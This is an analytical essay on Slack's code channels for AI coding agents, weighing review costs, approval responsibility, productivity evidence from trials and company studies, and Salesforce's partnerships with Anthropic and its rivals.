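Agent-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. The extra rounds could mean that the reviewers were careful or that the first drafts were poor, but either way each change took more of their attention. If a company's agents also open many more pull requests, its reviewers have even more work to do.

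Wang told reporters that Cognition's merged pull requests had grown tenfold in a few months while its staff grew by about 40%. If a person approved each one, the number of approvals per employee rose roughly sevenfold. A reviewer who used to spend an hour a day on pull requests would now need most of the working day to give each one the same care.

DeLanghe said on Chain of Thought that everyone, including Slack, is still figuring out how to review code when a "coding agent factory" produces it all day. She also warned that faster agents won't help a company whose code has to pass twenty checks by twenty teams. Removing some of those checks may be reasonable, but the company should know which faults each one catches.

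### Who is responsible for the approval?

A reviewer on GitHub normally approves a pull request under their own name, but approval in a busy channel can be less clear. When Slack Code launched, TNW warned that code channels make approval social, and that "a thumbs up in a busy channel is not a code review".

People in a group may each leave a task to someone else, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. No published study seems to have tested for it in code channels, but it could happen with the receipt page. Suppose the designer gives a thumbs up to the layout. The product manager asks the engineering lead only whether the approach is reasonable, and the lead says it is. The product manager sees two approvals and merges, although nobody has checked whether one customer could read another's receipt.

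The channel's openness might make this worse, because a colleague who sees eight other people there can easily assume that one of them has read the diff. But the channel history would show that nobody mentioned ownership of the receipts, which could help the team work out how it missed the fault.

DeLanghe said that as soon as she mentioned the launch, somebody asked who owns the code if a product manager ships it. She doesn't think one answer is correct for every company, and compared the question to deciding how to organize a company. A team can at least answer it for each change. The product manager could ask one engineer by name to approve the pull request in the repository, and ask whether a signed-in customer can open anyone else's receipt.

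## Does working this way make teams faster?

Coding agents could make a team faster wherever people run them, and sharing the session could increase or reduce that gain. Slack is selling the sharing, but most figures that Slack and its partners quote are about agents in general. Steigman says in the launch video that code channels are increasing Slack's "engineering velocity", but gives no number. Malte Ubl of Vercel says code channels let him complete tasks in Slack about ten times as complex as he could in threads, but he doesn't compare them with private sessions.

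### Seventy percent within a day

Steigman and Bowman write that over 70% of code channels "spin up and close within a single day ..." (pull request). This is the only statistic about the channels themselves. It follows a passage about Slack's own engineers, so the channels may all be Slack's. They can't belong to ordinary customers, because the post appeared on launch day. Partners such as GitHub had early access, and Slack doesn't specify whether it counted their channels.

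Slack also leaves out the number of channels, the size of the jobs and how long similar jobs took before. It doesn't explain how it treated channels that people closed without merging anything. The time "from idea" presumably starts when the agent opens the channel, which may be weeks after someone had the idea.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with the same work done in private tabs. Suppose a team gives its agents 100 tasks, of which 80 are small, such as fixing a wrong label, and 20 are large, such as building a new checkout page. If 68 of the small tasks and two of the large ones close within a day, the team can report that 70% of its channels close within a day. But if the same tasks would have taken just as long in private tabs, the team has gained no speed.

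The figure can also mislead a team that tracks it over time.

| What happens | Small tasks closed in a day | Large tasks closed in a day | Share closed in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team starts with 80 small and 20 large tasks | 68 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 70% |
| It adds 100 small tasks and works at the same speed | 153 of 180 | 2 of 20 | 77.5% |
| It keeps the original 100 tasks but cuts most large ones from ten days to three | 68 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 70% |

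Adding small tasks raises the figure although no task gets faster, while saving a week on most of the large tasks leaves it unchanged.

Most jobs in code channels may well be small. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers considered agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. Agents have improved a lot since then, but Slack still promotes code channels for small bugs. However, it advises people to keep the quickest exchanges in threads, so the jobs that reach a code channel may be somewhat larger than average. Nobody outside Slack can tell without data on the size of the jobs.

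### Ten times the pull requests and 65% of the code

Cognition's figure is larger. Wang told Nuñez and other reporters that merged pull requests had risen tenfold. With about 40% more staff, that is roughly seven times as many per person (10 divided by 1.4).

Cognition probably merges far more code than it used to, but Wang gave the figure before code channels launched. He described engineers who start one Devin task and then move on to another, which one person can do from a private window.

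Pull requests also vary too much for their number to measure value. One might correct a single letter while another adds a payment system, and a programmer can split one change into five. Bad work can even raise the count. The receipt page that let customers read each other's purchases would count as one merged pull request and its emergency repair as another, so a team that got the page right the first time would appear to have done half as much.

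In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its internal version of Claude Tag created 65% of its product team's code. That figure doesn't show whether the team produces more. If the team merged 100 changes a month before and still merges 100, with 65 of them from Claude, its output hasn't changed, although its programmers may have more time for other work. Anthropic doesn't specify what unit the percentage is based on, and customers may not have the same version. The figure also predates code channels by two months. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Google's chief executive said this year that AI generates 75% of the company's new code.

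Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, cites this figure but points out that it doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa's models still imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. That is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, but the gain would be large even if the true figure were somewhat lower.

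### What the controlled trials found

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The companies gave a random group of them an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Choosing the group at random separated the tool's effect from the habits of people who choose to use it. Those developers completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. The assistant was much simpler than today's agents.

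METR's own trial in early 2025 famously found the opposite. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. People still quote this result, but it's now mainly of historical interest.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers in 4% less. The true effect could be zero for either group, since the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

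METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, which are the jobs where AI helps most.

METR also had trouble measuring time because developers worked on other things while an agent ran. A trial of code channels would have even more trouble, since it would need to measure the time spent by everyone who joined in.

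### What happened in large companies and on GitHub

Observational studies are larger and more recent, though they can't fully separate the effect of agents from differences between the people who adopt them and those who don't. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and a terminal version of Copilot in early 2026. It used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to estimate how many pull requests first-week adopters would have merged without one. Over almost four months, those adopters merged 24% more than estimated (range 14.5% to 33.7%).

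The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so they have an interest in the result. But they also ran the same analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, as a sound analysis should. The result is awkward for Slack because these engineers produced more while using agents alone in a terminal, the way of working Slack Code is meant to replace.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a second company, which makes business software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

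Some of that rise occurred among all developers, whether or not they used AI. The researchers therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so the researchers consider their estimate closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

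The study also shows why Slack's 70% figure is a poor guide to output. The company was producing more, even though pull requests it labeled as AI-written took about 22% longer from the first saved edit to merge or closure than other pull requests of similar size by the same person in the same month.

A large increase in code also doesn't mean an equally large increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, from code suggestions to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of edits), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in four app marketplaces, but total use of new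 apps didn't rise. The study relies mostly on public projects, so its results may not apply to software that companies build for themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through a chain of stages. At each stage, people add effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what to release, to whatever arrives from the stage before. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. If people's effort stays fixed and the amount of incoming code grows by a factor of A, their formula makes the next stage's output grow by a factor of

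(θA⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on incoming code. If θ is 0.5, a value used only for illustration, a 1% rise in code initially raises the stage's output by 0.5%. Twice as much code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%. More code would not raise it further, because the people then limit output.

The best argument for Slack Code is that if reviews and decisions delay work, bringing the right people together sooner could help a company more than a faster agent would. Rob Seaman's remark that code is "no longer the bottleneck" fits these results well. But a code channel could also give the same busy people one more thing to read.

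None of these studies compares shared agent sessions with private ones, so they can't show which effect is larger. A company could find out by randomly assigning similar jobs to code channels or private sessions, then comparing the time to merge, the total hours spent and the repairs that followed. Slack is well placed to run this test on its own engineers, and the result would be much more useful than the 70% figure.

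### Learning from a colleague's prompt

Some benefits of sharing might not show up in how long a single job takes. In GoTranscript's transcript of the launch video, GitHub's Mario Rodriguez describes seeing a colleague's Copilot request work well, then trying it and building on it. The team then gets better at tasks it does repeatedly.

Some evidence suggests that people pick up tools this way. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied groups of engineers who shared a manager's manager. When more than a quarter of a group had recently used Copilot in the terminal, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as when nobody had. The researchers concede that this may be because similar people end up in the same groups. Engineers who try a tool because their colleagues use it also may not learn to use it well.

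Learning to use AI well does seem to matter, beyond just trying it. In He and colleagues' study, output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Productive people may simply use AI more, so we can't attribute all of the gain to practice. But if there is a skill to learn, and a code channel lets a newcomer copy a good request in their first week instead of discovering it in their sixth month, sharing could be quite valuable. A team could get some of this benefit for free by posting its best prompts in an ordinary channel.

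### Bugs that never reached a backlog

Seaman says in the launch video that coding agents mean "the end of product backlogs", the lists of work that teams haven't started, because anyone who notices a problem can have an agent deal with it immediately. Wang told reporters that Cognition's sales staff report many of its bugs in Slack. Seaman replied that at most companies such bugs never got onto the backlog, and that nobody knew how quickly an agent could fix them.

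This is probably a real benefit, but time saved is a bad way to measure it. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes "Cadillac tasks", where AI saves far more time than the work is worth. Suppose a misaligned icon would take a programmer four hours to fix by hand, but the company thinks the fix is worth only one hour of work, so nobody does it. With an agent, the fix takes 20 minutes of someone's attention. The agent appears to have saved three hours and 40 minutes, but the company has gained only 40 minutes' worth of value, because it was never going to spend four hours on the icon.

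AI can speed up individual tasks much more than it raises output over a whole job. METR (2026) works through an estimate in which tasks take 80% less time with Claude but total output rises by only about 17%, and considers even that likely to be too high. Workers report a similar gap. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded (METR, 2026). Both answers may be inflated, since developers in the early 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points.

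The company with the doubling target may have been clearing its backlog of bugs. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to about 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. But He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code. If many were new, part of the increase came from correcting mistakes the agents had introduced.

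Seaman's "end of product backlogs" also leaves out requests that teams postpone because they haven't decided whether they want them, rather than because programmers are busy. An agent can't do much about those. If small changes come to take almost no effort, people will probably ask for more of them, and someone will still have to decide which to reject.

### Old channels as a source of answers

Slack also promises that archived code channels will help later agents and employees, which could save them work. Suppose someone asks next year why the fitness app in GitHub's demonstration no longer shows customers a waitlist position of zero. The code channel would show that customers mistook zero for a confirmed place, which might not be clear from the code alone. Without that record, a programmer might restore the old numbering because it looks more logical.

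The benefit depends on how often someone has such a question, finds the right channel and gets a correct answer from it. Slack hasn't published figures for any of these. Many quick jobs will leave nothing worth finding, and a few thousand archived channels from typo fixes could make the useful ones harder to spot. A short note in the pull request would also explain the decision, and it would stay next to the code.

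### What everyone else's time costs

A code channel can easily use more time than it saves. If an agent saves a programmer an hour, but six colleagues each spend ten minutes reading along and commenting, the team has saved no time overall. That hour would be well spent if one of them stopped a week of work on the wrong feature, but wasted if the job was only to fix a typo. Jobs that are finished within a day therefore often benefit least from having colleagues involved.

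The partners know that interruptions are a problem, which is why Wang praises Devin for not answering every message. This would help, but Cognition offers no figures on how often Devin interrupts people. Even a quiet agent can't prevent interruptions from colleagues, such as a six-person discussion about a shade of orange.

Ubl describes a way of working that avoids most interruptions. He starts a task, and the agent contacts him when it finishes or needs an answer, with "zero expectation that I babysit it along the way". Wang expects everyone to be working with "dozens of agents at a time". Much of the speed would come from one person keeping many jobs moving at once. But Slack also argues that work is better checked when the team watches it, and an engineer with 24 agents can't follow 24 channels, nor can colleagues who each have 24 agents of their own. A team will probably have to decide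 job by job whether to watch an agent closely or leave it mostly unattended.

The extra output also makes more work for reviewers. At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer's load roughly doubled. *Vibe Coding* describes data from Faros AI, which tracks the work of 22,000 developers. In that data, individual gains had lasted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster.

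Agents are still fairly cheap compared with staff time, although their cost is rising quickly. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, according to He and colleagues. Pull requests per developer grew only about 1.7 times over the same period, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. If an hour of a programmer's time costs $100, the agent pays for itself once it saves about two hours a week, which a gain of 1.46 times would easily cover. At the same rate, the six colleagues who spent ten minutes each in the code channel cost $100, about five times as much as the agent's work on an average pull request.

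## Why does Slack host rival companies' agents?

Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and OpenAI compete for the same programmers, but Slack hosts all their agents in its channels and charges customers nothing extra. Customers pay the partner for its agent. Slack provides the conversation where someone first reports a bug, controls who can join, and gives people a place to interact with the agent.

The partners benefit because Slack reaches people they would struggle to reach alone. A support worker would probably never open a terminal to use Claude Code, but might well type @Claude under a customer's complaint. The partners also avoid building their own team chat. "We don't have to build a new interface here," a speaker says at the start of the launch video, according to GoTranscript.

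Slack benefits less directly. It earns money from subscriptions, so code channels pay off if they make customers less likely to leave. Suppose a company considers moving to Microsoft Teams to save money. If its programmers use agents in private windows, they can keep working the same way after the switch. But if they have used code channels for two years, the reasons for thousands of changes are in Slack, and Claude's pull requests link to Slack threads. The company could export the messages, but the links would probably stop working.

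Hosting several rivals also protects Slack. If it supported only Claude, companies that had standardized on Copilot would have little use for code channels, and Anthropic would have a strong bargaining position. The partners take more of a risk than Slack does. Once a company has paid for Copilot, a team that works with Devin in Slack can try it by typing a different name, and Slack loses nothing if the team switches.

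### Seaman's missing "runtime"

In the launch video, Rob Seaman says a large company typically already has contracts with AI companies, a store of its own data, connections to its apps and some approach to guardrails. He says it still lacks a link between its AI tools and the conversations where people make decisions, and a "runtime where employees can use these AI agents together".

A runtime is normally the software environment a program runs in. Seaman uses the word loosely, because agents such as Copilot and Devin run on their makers' cloud machines and Slack provides the shared channel.

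If Seaman is right, Slack is in a strong position because a company can't replace years of its own discussions the way it can fairly easily replace an AI model. Each job in a code channel adds to that record, which could make Slack harder to give up.

However, since February Slack has let outside agents search its messages from their own apps, so companies now need Slack Code only for the shared session.

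Salesforce quotes Seaman making a stronger version of the claim, that "AI only creates value when it's part of how a team actually works". This is wrong as stated, because Microsoft's engineers produced more while using agents alone in a terminal. More plausibly, companies miss some of the value when everyone works separately.

### What Salesforce needed from the launch

Salesforce bought Slack for $28 billion in 2021, according to ITPro's *Get used to working with AI teammates in Slack*. In December 2025, Slack's chief executive, Denise Dresser, left to become OpenAI's chief revenue officer. This gave OpenAI, a founding partner of Slack Code, an executive who knew Slack's business customers very well. At the launch eight months after Dresser left, Nuñez called Seaman Slack's interim chief executive, while Salesforce's press release listed Seaman as executive vice president and general manager.

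Nuñez also wrote that Salesforce "badly needs the story to land". Investors have worried that AI will weaken companies that sell business software by subscription. Many of these companies charge per user, so if agents take over work such as updating sales records, a customer may need fewer accounts, and the remaining employees may rarely open the software. *5 Biggest Channel Takeaways From Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) lists the same concern, whether subscription software will last, among the things Salesforce's resellers had to think about after the company's September conference.

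If people stop clicking through sales software and start asking agents to do things, Salesforce would like them to ask in Slack. Marc Benioff has said the company is rebuilding its entire user interface using Slack. A free coding feature won't add much revenue by itself, but it helps Salesforce argue that Slack is where agents work.

Other companies want the same position. CX Foundation (2026) reported in March that Zoom was promoting its assistant as a coordinator of agents across apps, and that Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, had bought the AI company Sana to become "the new front door for work".

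### The Claudeforce agreement

On 26 August 2026, six days after Slack Code launched, Salesforce and Anthropic announced an expanded partnership called Claudeforce. Salesforce (2026) says that Claude is now Slack's default model. It powers Slackbot, Claude Tag works with teams in channels, and Anthropic is a founding partner in Slack Code.

Anthropic and Salesforce also buy from each other. Anthropic prefers Slack for internal teamwork, and the notes for the Chain of Thought interview with Jaime DeLanghe mention how much of its code the company pushes through Slack. Salesforce is giving all its developers and office staff access to Claude Code and Claude Enterprise.

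Salesforce gives no figures, but The Next Web's *Salesforce is putting Claude at the centre of its products* reports that the company expects to spend about $300 million this year on Anthropic's tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill. Salesforce also owns a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion. A 6% rise in the value of that stake would equal the year's bill, so Salesforce has a strong interest in Anthropic's success as well as in its prices.

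The announcement gives one figure for Slack's benefits. Salesforce credits Slackbot with 8.1 million hours of productivity gains a year among its own employees. That would be about two hours a week for each of its roughly 76,000 employees, which is believable for an assistant that finds and summarizes messages. But Salesforce doesn't explain how it counted the hours, and the figure covers Slackbot, not code channels.

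Claudeforce is mostly about sales software. Its first product, Salesforce in Claude, is a plugin that lets salespeople prepare for meetings and update their records in Claude. This fits awkwardly with the case for Slack Code, because in August Seaman criticized AI as something people "go do alone in another tab", and within a week Salesforce was promoting a way for salespeople to do more of their work in Claude's own app.

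Techzine's *Claudeforce* argues that Salesforce is deliberately giving up control of the user interface while keeping control of the customer data, permissions and business rules beneath it. Whether a salesperson works in Claude or in Slack then matters much less, as long as every action passes through Salesforce. This strategy makes more sense for sales records, which Salesforce stores, than for code, which customers keep in GitHub or another repository. In Slack Code, Slack provides little besides the conversation and the interface.

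### Can Slack favor Claude and stay open?

The default model has little direct effect on a code channel. Typing @GitHub brings in Copilot and typing @Devin brings in Devin, whichever model Slack uses for its own assistant. TNW calls ChatGPT, Devin and Copilot founding partners, along with Anthropic. This suggests that Slack has chosen a supplier for its own features but lets customers choose theirs. Slack also has a good reason to keep that choice open, because a company that pays for Copilot could take its agent work elsewhere if Slack treated Copilot badly.

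On a less generous reading, Slack could steer work to the agent it prefers when users don't name one. Slackbot is built into Slack, and people tend to keep a default. If an employee asks Slackbot to fix a broken button, Slack could one day have it pass the job to Claude, and a company that also pays for Devin might never notice how often that happens. Slack also decides which outside agents can open code channels. It could favor Anthropic by approving competitors slowly or giving Claude new features first, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary delays.

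There is no good evidence that Slack has done any of this. OpenAI may not have finished the work to bring ChatGPT to code channels, though its absence might look suspicious. For now, the generous explanation fits the product better, but the $5 billion stake is a good reason to keep checking. Customers can watch whether Slackbot recommends particular agents and how long new partners wait for approval.

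The Next Web describes Salesforce's own dependence on Anthropic as the greater concern. Once Claude is the default across its products, Salesforce needs Anthropic to remain a partner. According to the article, Salesforce employees have already raised this concern about Claude Tag. Hosting Copilot and Devin reduces the risk a little for coding, but it doesn't give Slackbot another model.

### OpenAI's shared workspace

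Salesforce has a similar problem with OpenAI, which is both a partner and a competitor. At its developer conference on 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Space, where a team can work on shared material with AI. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as combining pieces of Slack, Notion and Google Drive. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) calls ChatGPT "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate" and claims 1.2 billion weekly users.

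ChatGPT's Space is built around documents. According to Keverenge's *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (2026), several people can edit a Page, comment on it and get help from ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents. OpenAI added shared slide editing on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Shared Slide Editing to ChatGPT Space for Teams* (2026). Scribner adds that teams can now set up shared development environments for Codex, which make it easier for people and the agent to pass code back and forth.

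Space therefore suits a team that wants to write a plan, turn it into slides and keep both up to date. Slack's canvases cover some of this, but a Page is meant to last, unlike a code channel, which closes when its task ends. Slack Code is better for a job that begins with a complaint in a busy channel, because the people who know about the problem are already there. It also lets a company use agents from competing suppliers, whereas the three helpers Keverenge lists are all from OpenAI.

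The more serious threat to Slack is that people might keep using it without opening it. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) tested a Dot that sorted incoming Slack requests and emails. The Dot warned that a new flight would clash with a meeting requested in a Slack message Shipper hadn't read. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 推出 ChatGPT 资料空间等 AI 协同工具*, a Chinese report on the launch, says that a new Slack message can also trigger a shared task in ChatGPT. In both cases, the message comes from Slack, but the person deals with it in OpenAI's product.

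This isn't yet a reason to leave Slack. Shipper liked Space but found Dots too buggy to recommend, with dropped messages and permission problems. OpenAI also seems to expect its customers to keep Slack. Its conference program included a session that followed an outage "from the first Slack message to a reviewed fix".

### Teams and shared coding tools

Microsoft owns both Teams and GitHub, so it can offer the chat app, the repository and the agent together. GitHub brought Copilot's coding agent to Teams in 2025. A user mentions GitHub in a conversation, and Copilot works in the background and returns a pull request. A company that already has Teams through its Microsoft subscription can use this without paying for a second chat service. The main thing Slack Code would add is a temporary channel for each job, with the diff and preview beside the discussion, which the 2025 Teams version didn't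 have.

Many companies don't have to choose one supplier for everything. Salesforce says over 150,000 customers use Microsoft apps inside Slack. CX Foundation reported that about 200,000 organizations pay for Slack, so the overlap between Slack's and Microsoft's customers is probably large, though the two sources may count customers differently.

Some coding tools have their own shared sessions. Replit, a browser-based tool, has for years let several people work in the same project. Its advantage over a code channel is that people can edit the code themselves. If an agent misspells a word on a button, a programmer can correct it in a few seconds, whereas in a code channel they would usually comment on the diff and wait for the agent. Slack's partners don't expect this to change soon. GitHub's Mario Rodriguez says in GoTranscript's text that the diff view doesn't mean Slack is becoming an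 IDE, an editor for writing and testing code.

Slack Code makes more sense than a shared editor when someone outside engineering knows something the engineers need. A support worker who knows why a checkout step exists, for example, probably has no account in the editor and wouldn't hear about the session. Two engineers rebuilding a payment system would be better off in an editor.

### From code to contracts and campaigns

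DeLanghe says in the launch video that software engineering is "just the beginning" for code channels. She gives the example of a marketing team using a channel with a custom agent to draft, review and release something like the launch event. Slack has also suggested using code channels to mark up legal contracts, and an IT department could use them for requests such as giving a new employee access to a database.

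Slack promoted code channels again in mid-September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. It advertised a keynote recap that would cover code channels, a new Slackbot and "Slack Surfaces", which bring Salesforce data and AI into Slack for uses such as sales deals. Moore (2026) reported in *You'll soon be able to talk to Slack* that two-way voice chat was also coming. But Millward's account of the conference centers on Claudeforce and other Salesforce products.

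As of early December, Slack doesn't appear to have released a version of code channels for marketing, legal or IT teams. A marketing team can ask an approved agent such as Claude to open a code channel and write a plan in a canvas. But the team can't yet do quite what DeLanghe described, because a custom agent needs developer interfaces that Slack has opened only to selected partners.

Checking would also be harder. Suppose an agent revises a supplier's contract and changes the cancellation notice period from 30 days to 90. A comparison of the two versions shows the new number, but no automated test can detect the problem. A lawyer has to know that the company wanted to be able to leave quickly. If the lawyer misses the change, the company may not find out until it tries to cancel two years later.

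Code can contain hidden mistakes too, as the receipt page did. But programmers can write a test for that mistake once they think of it, run the test after every later change, and usually restore the old version if something breaks. A company can't take back a marketing email after 200,000 customers have received it, and it may need the other side's consent to correct a signed contract. This work also doesn't normally pass through a repository that can block unapproved changes, so someone would have to build an approval step into the email system or the contract software.

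IT requests fall in between, because it is easy to check that the new employee can open the database but much harder to check that they can't open anything else.

Visibility may help more with marketing than with code. Most employees can't read a diff, but nearly all can read a draft advertisement, and someone in customer support may notice that its promise about delivery times is false. Contracts benefit less, because fewer people can judge them and a company often has good reason to keep them in a private channel.

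### How many teams use it?

The public figures offer little evidence on this question. CX Foundation reports 200,000 paying organizations, but that figure covers Slack as a whole. It also reported in March, five months before Slack Code launched, that the number of brands building custom agents for Slack had increased 300% since January. Slack gave its 70% figure without the number of channels.

Even a total number of channels would be hard to interpret. Every task gets a new channel, so a high total could come from a few teams that opened hundreds each or from thousands that opened one and never returned. It would be more useful to know how many of the teams that tried Slack Code in September were still opening channels in December.
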